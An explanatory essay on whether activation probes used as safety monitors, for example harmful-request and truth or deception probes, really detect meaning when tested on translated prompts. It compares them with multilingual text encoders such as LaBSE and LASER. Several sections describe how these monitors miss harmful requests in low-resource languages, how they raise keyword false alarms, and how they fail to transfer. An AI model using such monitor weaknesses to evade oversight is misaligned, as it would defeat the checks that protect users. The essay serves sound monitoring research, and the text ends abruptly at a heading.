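# Why translation robustness alone does not show that a probe reads model-internal meaning

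## Activation probes, text-only classifiers and the translation test

An activation probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes while processing a text to predict some property of the text, such as whether a user's request is harmful. Researchers have also trained probes to detect false statements, deceptive answers and the triggers of planted backdoors. Probes are appealing largely because they are cheap to run. Having a second language model check every request can double the cost of running the first, whereas a probe uses numbers the first model has already produced. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect cyber-attack requests, and its findings informed the probes Google now runs on public versions of its Gemini models.

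A probe could score well while doing little more than filtering for keywords. Harmful requests tend to contain words like "bomb" or "malware", which affect the model's activations, and a classifier could do well by relying on those effects alone. One popular check is to translate the test prompts into another language. The argument is that if the probe still works without any of the English words, it must have detected the prompts' meaning. How strongly the result supports this conclusion depends on what else survives translation and on how we define "detecting meaning".

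### From a prompt to a score

A language model splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to every vector, drawing partly on earlier tokens, so the vector at the last token can carry information about the whole prompt. A token's vector after a given layer is called an activation, and a probe takes it as input. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, probed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each activation. They used the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reply.

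Other researchers use different tokens. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, averages the vectors of the last eight tokens, and Kramár and colleagues combine information from every token at a layer near the middle of the model. This choice partly determines what a probe finds. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, extracted activations from the same layer in two ways, once by taking the largest value across all the prompt's tokens and once from the final token only. The two resulting "harm directions" were about 73 degrees apart, not far from a right angle, yet both separated harmful from harmless prompts well.

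The usual probe is a logistic regression. It has one weight for each number in the activation *x*, and it multiplies, adds up and shifts the total by an offset *b*:

$$s = w \cdot x + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

Here *s* is the score and *p* is the estimated probability that the prompt is harmful. For a toy activation of two numbers, *x* = (2, −1), with weights *w* = (1.5, 0.5) and *b* = −1, the score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a probability of about 0.82. Training keeps the language model frozen and adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is high for the prompts labelled harmful and low for the others.

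Balani and Panda fitted 3,584 weights to 450 prompts. When weights outnumber examples, many settings fit the training prompts perfectly, and nothing in the fitting procedure favours one that follows meaning over one that follows vocabulary. A penalty on large weights narrows the choice only by size. Researchers already worried that probe accuracy alone is weak evidence. To measure the problem, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gave every word a random label, so that a probe could succeed on this "control task" only by memorising words. A small neural-network probe scored 97.3% on real part-of-speech labels and 92.8% on the random ones, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%.

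### Grading a classifier

Most results in this field are given as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, and two harmless prompts score 0.6 and 0.2. The harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.3 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

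AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change when every score falls by the same amount. Translation may cause such a drop. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, found that harmful prompts in low-resource languages, those with little text on the web, receive lower harmfulness scores than prompts in widely used languages, even where they remain separable from harmless prompts in the same language. A threshold that works in English can then miss these harmful prompts even if the AUROC stays the same.

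A monitor that screens ordinary traffic must also raise few false alarms. A stricter measure for that purpose is TPR at 1% FPR, the share of harmful prompts caught when the threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless ones. With 1,000 harmless and 200 harmful prompts, the threshold would be set so that exactly 10 harmless prompts score above it. If 150 harmful prompts also score above it, the TPR at 1% FPR is 75%. A classifier can have a high AUROC and still do badly on this measure. Llorente-Saguer tested a publicly available safety classifier that had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 30% of harmful prompts at 1% FPR.

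### What a word-count classifier has to go on

A text-only baseline is a classifier for the same task that uses the prompt's text and nothing from the probed model. The simplest ones count words. The standard method, TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), multiplies the number of times a word occurs in a text by a factor that shrinks as more of the texts contain the word. In the basic version, that factor is the logarithm of the ratio of the total number of texts to the number that contain the word.

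Take a collection of just two English prompts, "How do I build a bomb?" and "How do I build a shed?". The words "how", "do", "I", "build" and "a" occur in both, so their factor is ln(2/2) = 0. "Bomb" and "shed" occur in one prompt each, and their factor is ln(2/1), about 0.69. (Software packages usually smooth the formula so that common words keep some weight, which changes nothing essential.)

| English vocabulary | How do I build a bomb? | How do I build a shed? | ¿Cómo construyo una bomba? | ¿Cómo construyo un cobertizo? |
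|---|---|---|---|---|
| how, do, I, build, a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bomb | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| shed | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |

A logistic regression on these numbers would learn a positive weight for "bomb" and a negative one for "shed", and would sort the English prompts without error. The Spanish columns contain only zeros, so both Spanish prompts get the same score, the offset *b*, and the AUROC drops from 1.0 to 0.5. Real translations share some text with the English, such as names, numbers and loanwords, and a classifier that counts character sequences would still find "bomb" inside "bomba". It would not find that match in Amharic or Telugu, which use different scripts.

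On familiar English data, simple text-only classifiers can do almost as well as probes. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared probes for malicious prompts with a naive Bayes classifier that used only counts of words and short word sequences. The naive Bayes classifier's accuracy ranged from 0.84 to 1.00 across combinations of datasets and was mostly above 0.95, while the probes were close to perfect. The probes also raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming vocabulary, such as a question about killing a Python process. Similar accuracy does not prove that two classifiers use the same cues, but the false alarms are hard to explain unless the probes rely heavily on the words themselves. On a different task, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) used a TF-IDF classifier as its lower bound and found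 it significantly worse than the probe on the evaluation data.

### The translation test

Translation looks like a neat way to take the keywords away. Balani and Panda carried out a typical version:

1. Train the probe on English activations only, and measure its AUROC on English prompts held out from training.
2. Translate the prompts by machine. They used an open translation model, NLLB-200, and nine target languages from French to Amharic.
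3. Run the translated prompts through the same language model, take the activations at the same layer and token, and score them with the English probe, without any retraining.
4. Compare the AUROC in each language with the AUROC in English.

Retention expresses the comparison as a single number, the share of the above-chance performance that remains:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{AUROC after translation} - 0.5}{\text{AUROC before translation} - 0.5}$$

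With harmless prompts worded much like the harmful ones, the Qwen probe in this experiment had an AUROC of 0.997 in English, 0.993 in French, 0.786 in Swahili and 0.561 in Amharic. Swahili's margin over chance (0.5) is therefore 0.286, compared with 0.497 for English, which is a retention of 58%. Retention is 99% for French and 12% for Amharic. Dividing the raw AUROCs would give Amharic 56%, which greatly overstates the performance of a probe that is barely better than chance. With harmless prompts that differ plainly from the harmful ones, Amharic retention was 95%. Retention should be reported alongside the AUROCs, because a classifier that falls from 0.60 to 0.58 retains 80% even though it is weak in both languages.

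AUROC may fall because the probe depended on English wording, because the translation garbled the prompt, or because the language model handles the target language poorly. To check the translations, Balani and Panda translated them back into English and measured their overlap with the originals. Telugu and Vietnamese had almost equal overlap, yet replacing the plainly different harmless prompts with the similar ones lowered the probe's AUROC by 0.208 in Telugu and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Translation quality alone is therefore a poor explanation for the Telugu result.

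Some versions of the test measure the probe's confidence as well as its ranking of examples. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) trains an English logistic probe at every layer, applies it directly to other languages, and treats reduced confidence as a sign that the model keeps those languages in separate "silos". That inference needs care because Aziz and colleagues found that scores can fall while the probe still separates the classes.

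The idea also predates the current multilingual safety papers. In preliminary work at Anthropic, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues converted a test set of bioweapons-related prompts into languages including Korean and Hebrew, and into base64, which encodes text as letters and digits. A classifier on the raw activations reached an AUROC of 0.90, while one on "features", sparser units extracted from the activations by a second network, reached 0.96. The team took the gap as a hint that features generalise better to unfamiliar formats.

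A paraphrase test does the same within one language. The researcher rewrites the prompts without changing their meaning and scores them with the original probe. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, ran this test on probes that distinguished a version of a model fine-tuned on correct answers from a version fine-tuned on plausible wrong ones. The prompts were rewritten at three levels, by swapping words, restructuring sentences, and translating into another language and back. AUROC fell from at least 0.9997 to between 0.52 and 0.59 at every level, and Zolfaghari concludes that the probe's direction depends heavily on how the training questions were phrased. Another result in the paper fits poorly with that conclusion. Probes trained on the same original questions scored 0.99 or better in four of five models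 on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark with entirely different questions. Dependence on phrasing should have lowered those scores too, so the paraphrase experiment may have changed something besides the wording.

### Three claims behind "the probe reads meaning"

If a probe passes the translation test, the weakest claim this could support is that its score depends on what the text says rather than on its particular words. Translation tests this claim directly because it changes nearly all the words and is meant to preserve the content.

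A stronger claim is that the probe gets something from the activations that a separate text encoder, given the same prompt, would not recover as well. The activations of a frozen model are a fixed function of the prompt, so they cannot contain information about a particular prompt that its text lacks. Any advantage must come from the information being easier for a simple classifier to extract from the activations. An obvious baseline is a multilingual sentence embedding, a vector from an encoder trained to give translations similar vectors. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) makes a comparison of this general kind for predictions about events in stories, with vectors from Google's gemini-embedding-2 in place of the activations and the same data splits and fitting procedure for both. According to the paper, better results from the activations would show an advantage over those particular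 embeddings and classifiers, but not that the text lacks the predictive information.

The third claim is that the probe has found a state this model uses when it produces its output. Probes can detect information that a model never uses, as Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) points out in *Before the Word*, and reading an activation does not establish what it means. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, similarly accepts probing as evidence that a property "is encoded" but not that "the model uses" it. To show that the model uses the property, a researcher has to remove the relevant part of the activation, or replace it with the same part from another prompt, and check whether the output changes.

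A probe can easily track content across languages without outperforming an outside encoder or detecting anything the model uses. For example, a probe for whether a prompt is about cooking might still work when the prompt is translated into French or Swahili. An off-the-shelf encoder might work equally well, and deleting the probe's direction from the activations might leave the model's recipes unchanged. The probe would then reveal nothing about how the model writes recipes. Passing the translation test supports the claim that a probe tracks more than wording. The dispute is over how far it also supports the claims that the probe has an advantage over outside encoders and that the model uses what the probe detects.

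## The case that surviving translation shows a probe reads meaning

If a probe trained on English prompts still works on Swahili prompts, English vocabulary cannot be the reason. The natural explanation is that the probe detects something the model computes from the content.

The geometry of activations makes this argument stronger than it may first appear. A linear probe with weights *w* can work in Swahili only if harmful Swahili prompts lie, on average, further along *w* than harmless ones:

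$$w \cdot (\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}) > 0$$

Here each μ is the average activation of the Swahili prompts in that class, and the gap must be large compared with the spread of the scores. Fitting *w* to English doesn't guarantee this. Suppose Qwen2.5-7B, with 3,584 numbers per activation, encoded harm in Swahili along a direction unrelated to the English one. The cosine between two random directions in that many dimensions is typically about 1/√3584, or 0.017, so they are almost perpendicular. Real activations are not spread evenly over all the dimensions, so chance overlaps can be larger, but a high AUROC in many languages would still be very unlikely to arise by chance.

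A concept shared across languages would explain why a probe survives translation, without relying on coincidence. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025), for example, provides independent evidence that language models have such concepts.

### Harmfulness in 23 languages

The best evidence for this view comes from Aziz and colleagues. Language models often answer harmful requests in low-resource languages when they would refuse the same requests in English. A model might do this because it fails to recognise the request as harmful, or because it recognises the harm and answers anyway, and we can't tell which from its output alone.

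To tell them apart, the researchers studied three models in 23 languages, grouped by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Ten high-resource languages had more than 1% each, and seven medium-resource languages had between 0.1% and 1%. The six below 0.1% were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Each language had 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts, with Google Translate supplying the non-English versions. The share of harmful prompts that the models refused fell steeply:

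| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% |

In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its behaviour gave no sign that it distinguished between them.

The researchers then averaged the final-token activations of harmful prompts in the high-resource languages, did the same for harmless prompts, and subtracted one average from the other. They scaled the difference to length 1 to get a "harmfulness direction" *v*. A prompt's harmfulness score is *h* · *v*, where *h* is its activation. This probe is simpler than logistic regression because nothing is fitted beyond the two averages.

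Most languages had an AUROC above 0.85 on this score, and even the weakest low-resource results were far above chance. Several combinations of model and language had a high AUROC but a low refusal rate. This can happen because, as the previous section described, harmful prompts in low-resource languages get lower scores but mostly stay above the harmless ones. For illustration, suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a model refuses anything above 2. If harmful English prompts average 4 and harmless ones 0, the model refuses 98% of the harmful prompts. If the harmful average is only 1.5 in another language and the harmless average is still 0, the AUROC is 0.86, but the model refuses only 31% of the harmful prompts.

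Aziz and colleagues conclude that the models represent harmfulness but that this representation does not reliably produce a refusal, so missing information about harm cannot explain many of the failures in low-resource languages. They also found that adding or removing the direction inside the model changed how often it refused. This is evidence that the direction affects refusal, which a translation test alone cannot provide.

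The calibration experiments also fit the idea of a shared concept. One or two labelled examples of each class in the target language were often enough to find a better threshold. With so few examples, the direction from high-resource languages usually did better than one computed from the target language. The low-resource languages mostly lacked a suitable threshold. A ten-direction version of the classifier also beat a random direction in all three models when both used the same target-language examples to set their thresholds.

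The result extends beyond machine-translated prompts. On MultiJail, where native speakers translated the harmful prompts, the best Gemma classifier reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on harmful and on harmless prompts) of 0.933. On IndoSafety, which includes prompts that native speakers wrote about risks specific to Indonesia, it reached 0.902. The weakest categories were privacy leaks, misleading information and overreliance on chatbots. The paper notes that these prompts are worded less explicitly than many requests about weapons or crime. The weaker results could mean that the classifier relies on explicit words, or only that such prompts are less clearly harmful.

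Neither the main text nor the appendices include a text-only baseline. The classifier's two controls are the random direction and OMNIGuard, which is itself a classifier on the model's activations. The appendices use text-only models only for other purposes. They use two safety classifiers, Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard, to double-check whether the replies were refusals, and a sentence encoder, SBERT, to check the translations by comparing the English originals with versions translated back into English. The experiment did not include a harmfulness classifier trained on SBERT's vectors, so it cannot show whether the activations separate the prompts better than an outside encoder would.

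The choice of harmless prompts also matters. The harmful prompts come from collections of attacks such as AdvBench, and the harmless ones come from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, so the two are easy to tell apart. Balani and Panda's Amharic probe did well on an easy contrast but barely beat chance when the harmless prompts resembled the harmful ones.

### Stakes and confidence

Wiryadi (2026) ran a smaller test on the probes from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, which flag conversations where a model's output could lead to significant harm. The test was a five-week project for BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses. Wiryadi translated the evaluation datasets into Indonesian, a language absent from the training data, and scored them without retraining the probes.

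| Probed model | Mean AUROC, original | Mean AUROC, Indonesian | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 12 | 0.9046 | 0.8957 | 98% |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 32 | 0.8972 | 0.8873 | 98% |

Translation caused a loss of about 1%. Moving from the synthetic training data to realistic benchmarks caused a much larger loss, between 6% and 13%, which Wiryadi considers the more pressing problem for anyone who wants to deploy these probes.

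This may not be transfer from English alone to Indonesian. The synthetic training set in the original paper has 4,862 English examples, 1,078 in Hindi, 1,052 in German and 1,008 in French. If Wiryadi kept that mixture, the probe had already learned to work in four languages, and training had already penalised weights that helped only in English. The original paper also trained probes on examples in one language, tested them on the others, and found no significant effect on accuracy. But GPT-4o wrote those examples directly in each language, so this tested transfer between languages rather than translated prompts.

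Harmfulness and stakes are properties of the conversation, so translation should leave them unchanged. *Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026) examines whether the model answers a question correctly, which translation can change. Qwen3 8B got 18% of one set of questions right in French, 26% in English and 12% in Japanese. The researchers trained a linear probe on French questions to predict whether each answer was correct, then applied it unchanged to five other languages.

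The French probe's AUROC on that set was 0.82 in French and Spanish, 0.73 in Polish and 0.70 in English, using activations from the last token of the answer. A probe trained on Polish reached 0.82 in Polish, so the French probe missed some of the signal in the Polish activations. Kyriakou and colleagues found that performance broadly declined as languages became less similar, and they interpret the transfer as evidence that the languages share confidence features.

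French and Spanish have many related words, so vocabulary that survives translation might explain some of the Spanish result. It is a poor explanation for the Russian result, because Russian uses a different script. With activations from the end of the question, before the model had answered, the AUROC was 0.72 in Russian and 0.73 in French. This kind of probe seems more likely to detect something about the model itself, since the labels depend on what the model gets right. But someone who sees only the question could also partly predict the labels, because a question about an obscure fact looks obscure in any language.

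### The precedent of truth directions

Before these multilingual experiments, researchers were already drawing conclusions about meaning from changes of wording. In the influential *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. Earlier classifiers trained on affirmative statements, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", had failed on statements containing "not", which suggested they had learned something that only correlated with truth in the training data.

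Bürger and colleagues explained the failure with two directions. They approximated the activation *a* of a statement as

$$a \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *p* is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction *t*<sub>G</sub> always points from false to true. The other direction, *t*<sub>P</sub>, reverses when the statement is negated.

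Subtracting a false statement from a true one gives 2(*t*<sub>G</sub> + *t*<sub>P</sub>) for affirmative statements and 2(*t*<sub>G</sub> − *t*<sub>P</sub>) for negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements will therefore learn something close to *t*<sub>G</sub> + *t*<sub>P</sub>. Along that direction, the gap between true and false negated statements is proportional to

$$(t_G + t_P) \cdot (t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2$$

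If the two vectors have similar lengths, the gap is close to zero, and a probe that did very well in training fails on negations. Training on both affirmative and negated statements makes it possible to isolate *t*<sub>G</sub>.

A classifier built on *t*<sub>G</sub> reached 94% accuracy on topics left out of training and 75% on statements joined by "and" or "or", which were also absent from its training data. It also distinguished lies from truthful replies in role-playing scenarios, such as an estate agent hiding a termite problem. Its accuracy on these scenarios was 95% in the first version of the paper and 93.8% in the conference slides by Bürger and colleagues.

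The main experiments in that first version did not include translation. A reader of a summary of *Truth is Universal* on the forum LessWrong asked whether *t*<sub>G</sub> might be a combination of other features, in which case the probe could fail on French text. The team conceded that it could not rule this out, since nobody can test every change in the data, and pointed to the changes under which the direction had still worked.

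Later work found cases where truth probes fail to transfer. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among five types of truth, but probes trained on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, did not transfer to those types. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found poor transfer between tasks and concluded that there is no universal truth signal. A probe may well be unaffected by changes in topic or language and still fail when the kind of falsehood changes.

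Truth probes provide one of the clearer cases where wording alone does not explain a probe's accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained text-only classifiers on the same data as some earlier truth probes by Marks and Tegmark. After training on comparisons of numbers, the text-only classifier scored 0.49 on statements about what Spanish words mean, where chance was 0.50. Probes on two sizes of Llama-2 both scored 0.97. But when the training comparisons all used "larger than" and the test comparisons used "smaller than", the text-only classifier scored 0.00 and the probe on the smaller model scored 0.07. Both were probably following a rule like "true if the first number is bigger", which gives the wrong answer whenever the comparison is reversed.

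### What translation rules out

A probe can still depend on individual words after passing a translation test. The high-stakes probe flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", and stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency". If the Indonesian word for "emergency" produces similar activations, a probe could make the same mistake in Indonesian. It would then transfer between languages by responding to the meaning of one word rather than to what the whole message was about.

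A classifier that matched only English text would perform close to chance in Amharic or Burmese. The harmfulness direction did far better than that in every language Aziz and colleagues tested, including those with their own scripts. English keywords may contribute to a probe's performance in English, but they cannot fully explain the performance of a probe that passes such a test.

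## The case that any multilingual text encoder would pass the same test

Even if the test rules out English keywords, the probe may not have found anything specific to the language model. A classifier that used multilingual sentence embeddings, without access to that model, might do just as well. If harmful English prompts occupy one region of the embedding space, their Swahili translations should fall in roughly the same region, and a classifier trained only on English should work on the translations too. On this view, any good multilingual text representation would support a classifier that passes the test, so a probe's success shows only that the model's activations are one such representation.

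### How LaBSE learns to match translations

Google built translation robustness into its LaBSE encoder on purpose. In *Language-agnostic BERT Sentence Embedding*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained a 12-layer network to fill in hidden words. Some inputs were in one language, and others paired a sentence with its translation, so the network could use words in one language to fill gaps in the other.

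Filling gaps does not by itself align whole sentences. XLM-R Large, an earlier multilingual network, found the correct translation of a sentence only 57.3% of the time in a test covering about three dozen languages. LaBSE's alignment comes mainly from a second stage of training:

1. Take a batch of 4,096 pairs, each made up of a sentence and its translation.
2. Run every sentence through the encoder separately, using the same weights for all languages.
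3. Take one vector of 768 numbers for each sentence from the last layer, and scale it to length 1.
4. Compare each sentence's vector with those of all the translations in the batch.
5. Adjust the weights so that each sentence is most similar to its own translation.

The quantity that training reduces is the additive margin softmax loss:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{s_{ii}-m}}{e^{s_{ii}-m}+\sum_{j\neq i}e^{s_{ij}}},\qquad \text{loss}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\ln p_i$$

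Here *N* is the number of pairs in the batch, *x*<sub>i</sub> is the vector of the *i*-th sentence, *y*<sub>i</sub> is the vector of its translation, and *y*<sub>j</sub> is the vector of another sentence's translation. The similarity *s*<sub>ij</sub> is the dot product of *x*<sub>i</sub> and *y*<sub>j</sub>, so *s*<sub>ii</sub> is the similarity of a sentence and its own translation. Feng and colleagues set the margin *m* to 0.3. The fraction *p*<sub>i</sub> works like the probability of picking the right translation out of the batch. The loss falls as that probability rises, so training pulls translations together and pushes other sentences apart. The full loss adds the same calculation from translations to sources.

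Suppose the batch contains only the bomb and shed questions from earlier. The English bomb question has a similarity of 0.8 with its Spanish translation and 0.6 with the Spanish shed question. Without a margin, the fraction is 0.55 and the English question's loss is 0.60. The margin lowers 0.8 to 0.5, so the fraction drops to 0.475 and the loss rises to 0.74. Training therefore keeps increasing the correct pair's similarity even though it is already higher than the incorrect pair's.

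Dot products of unit vectors range only from −1 to 1, so even the best possible arrangement would give the right translation a probability of about 0.2% against 4,095 wrong candidates. Feng and colleagues therefore multiply the vectors by 10 during training to widen the range. The trained encoder found the correct translation 95.0% of the time in a selection of 36 languages and 83.7% across all 112 in the test. It also did well in more than 30 languages that were not in its training data.

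### Other routes to the same invariance

*Massively Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer and Beyond* (Artetxe and Schwenk, 2018) trained LASER, an older encoder, on 93 languages together with a decoder that translated each sentence into English or Spanish. The decoder's only information about the source sentence was a single vector of 1,024 numbers, and the encoder received no label for the input language. Two sentences with the same translation had to give the decoder the same information, so training encouraged the encoder to produce similar vectors for them. After training, Artetxe and Schwenk kept only the encoder.

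"Massively Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer and Beyond" reports what amounts to a translation test on a text-only classifier, with no access to a chatbot's internals. The classifier was trained in English to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, then applied unchanged to professional translations. Accuracy was 73.9% in English, 72.6% in German, 71.4% in Chinese and 62.2% in Swahili, compared with about 33% for guessing.

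Developers can also train an encoder on paraphrases instead of translations. If each *y*<sub>i</sub> in the loss is a rewording of *x*<sub>i</sub> in the same language, training moves the vectors of rewordings closer together, and a classifier on those vectors should pass a paraphrase test. Developers can also train one encoder for both kinds of invariance. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026), a comparison of Wikipedia's language editions, uses a "paraphrase-distilled" encoder alongside LaBSE. To build such an encoder, developers first train a "teacher" on English paraphrases, then train a "student" to give both an English sentence and its translation the vector that the teacher gives the English sentence.

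LaBSE and LASER are no longer the obvious choices for a strong baseline. *ALEE* (2026), a test of embeddings in many languages, includes current open encoders such as Qwen3-Embedding-8B, EmbeddingGemma, and versions of IBM's Granite, Jina and multilingual E5. Google, Mistral and OpenAI sell access to their own encoders. Developers often build these newer encoders for search and train them on much more than translations, so a high score on English search tasks doesn't guarantee that an encoder gives translations similar vectors.

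### From similar vectors to similar scores

A linear classifier inherits the encoder's invariance because its score cannot change much when its input changes little. Let *x* be the vector of an English prompt and *x′* the vector of its translation. The offset *b* cancels when we subtract one score from the other, which leaves

$$|s(x)-s(x')| = |w\cdot(x-x')| \le \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

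The inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) limits the shift in score to the length of the weight vector times the distance between the two inputs. For unit vectors, the distance follows from their cosine similarity:

$$\lVert x-x'\rVert=\sqrt{2-2\cos\theta}$$

If the cosine is 0.95, the two vectors are √0.1, or about 0.316, apart. With a weight vector of length 4, the score can move by at most 1.26. A prompt that scored 3 in English (an estimated probability of 0.95) would still score at least 1.74 in translation, a probability of at least 0.85. A prompt that scored 1 could drop below zero, which would change its classification.

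The same limit also restricts how far translation can lower the AUROC. Translation can move each score by at most 1.26, so it cannot reverse the order of a harmful prompt and a harmless one if the harmful prompt scores more than about 2.5 higher in English.

Real translations are often further apart than this. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (Skórski, 2026) translated about 50,000 English social media posts into Polish with Claude Sonnet. The average cosine between the LaBSE vectors of a post and its translation was 0.889, compared with about 0.30 for unrelated pairs. Three papers that used other encoders report lower figures. *Targum* (2026) compares chapters of the New Testament across languages, *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) compares English stories about personal conflicts with Chinese translations, and *G-IdiomAlign* (2026) compares definitions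 of idioms with matching meanings in different languages.

| Texts | Encoder | Average cosine | Distance at that cosine | Largest shift if weights have length 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English posts and Polish translations | LaBSE | 0.889 | 0.47 | 1.88 |
| New Testament chapters | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.823 | 0.59 | 2.38 |
| Definitions of matching idioms | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.78 | 0.66 | 2.65 |
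| English stories and Chinese translations | Multilingual MiniLM | 0.71 | 0.76 | 3.05 |
| Definitions of matching idioms | OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.67 | 0.81 | 3.25 |

A shift of 3 would ruin many classifiers, but these are worst cases. The score moves by the full amount only if the difference between the two vectors points exactly along *w*, because any part of the difference at right angles to *w* has no effect. If translation into Polish moved every vector by the same amount in the same direction, every score would change equally and the ranking would stay the same.

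Skórski also trained linear classifiers on the LaBSE vectors to detect moral themes. On Reddit posts, the AUROC for care was 0.850 in English and 0.843 in Polish, and the median gap across 50 combinations of theme and data source was 0.018. But each language seems to have had its own classifier. If so, the result is evidence that moral cues remain in the vectors after translation, but only indirect evidence that a classifier trained on English would find them in Polish.

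The inequality holds for any vectors, including a language model's activations. An activation probe and an encoder-based classifier can therefore both keep working on translated text because translations lie close together along *w*. The encoder's developers trained for this closeness directly, whereas in the language model it emerged from training for other purposes.

### Where the encoders fall short

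The word "any" in this argument is too strong. LASER's ability to match English sentences with their translations depended heavily on the language, and it was poor in several of the languages that researchers now use to test probes:

| Language | Training sentences | Errors in finding the translation |
|---|---|---|
| German | 8.7 million | 0.9% |
| Telugu | 33,000 | 18.4% |
| Swahili | 173,000 | 45.6% |
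| Amharic | 88,000 | 60.7% |
| Khmer | 625 | 77.0% |

LaBSE greatly improved the overall average, but newer encoders still perform unevenly across languages. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) compared 200 translation pairs in each of three language pairs. Dedicated embedding models generally aligned translations better than generative language models. Qwen3-Embedding seemed to excel at German and English, but it may have done worse than some generative models on French and Hindi.

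Cosines from different encoders are hard to compare. In *G-IdiomAlign*, the same 18,785 pairs of definitions had an average cosine of 0.67 with OpenAI's encoder and 0.78 with Qwen's. Qwen's encoder may align languages better, or it may give higher similarities to all pairs, related or not. In the second case, a classifier would need larger weights to separate harmful from harmless prompts, which would cancel the benefit of the shorter distances. A low cosine also does not prove that a translation is bad. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* points out that a good translator may replace a culture-specific phrase with a local equivalent.

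Alignment also tends to be better for broad content than for fine distinctions. *Cross-lingual Comparison of Research Funding Projects with Multilingual Sentence-BERT* (2026) embedded descriptions of Japanese research projects in the original and in machine translation. The embeddings worked well enough for large-scale comparisons between countries, but the choice of language affected finer relationships in meaning. Figurative language also causes retrieval errors. *Hubness, Not Anisotropy, Drives Cross-Lingual Retrieval Asymmetry in Multilingual Embedding Models* (2026) tested five commercial-grade encoders on 6,518 idioms and proverbs in English, Bangla, Hindi and Arabic. A search from one language could find the right translation while the reverse search failed.

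This matters for safety classifiers because harmless prompts can closely resemble harmful ones. LaBSE's loss pushes each sentence away from the other sentences in its batch, but a batch of random sentences will seldom contain both a question about building a bomb and one about defusing it, so training does little to separate such a pair. Feng and colleagues tried adding deliberately similar wrong answers and found no further gain, but they measured how well the encoder found translations, not how well it detected harm. An encoder-based classifier should pass a translation test fairly easily when the harmless prompts are everyday instructions. It is less certain to pass when they are close lookalikes, which Balani and Panda's Amharic probe failed on.

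*Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) argues that closer alignment does not always improve transfer in multilingual encoders. The score-shift inequality suggests one reason, which is that training can bring translations closer in hundreds of directions that a particular classifier ignores while leaving them just as far apart along *w*.

Political scientists have studied these questions because they compare party manifestos written in many languages. Licht compared classifiers that used multilingual sentence embeddings with word-count classifiers that used machine-translated manifestos, and argued that the embeddings were an attractive alternative. *Comparing Architectures for Supervised Political Scaling* (2026), which estimates parties' positions from more than a thousand manifestos, cites a 2023 comparison by Nikolaev and colleagues in which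 machine translation and multilingual models gave almost identical results. A text-only system can evidently handle different languages in more than one way. Manifestos are an easier case than short prompts in Khmer, though, because those in this dataset average about a thousand sentences each and errors on single sentences can largely cancel out.

### What survival does to the odds

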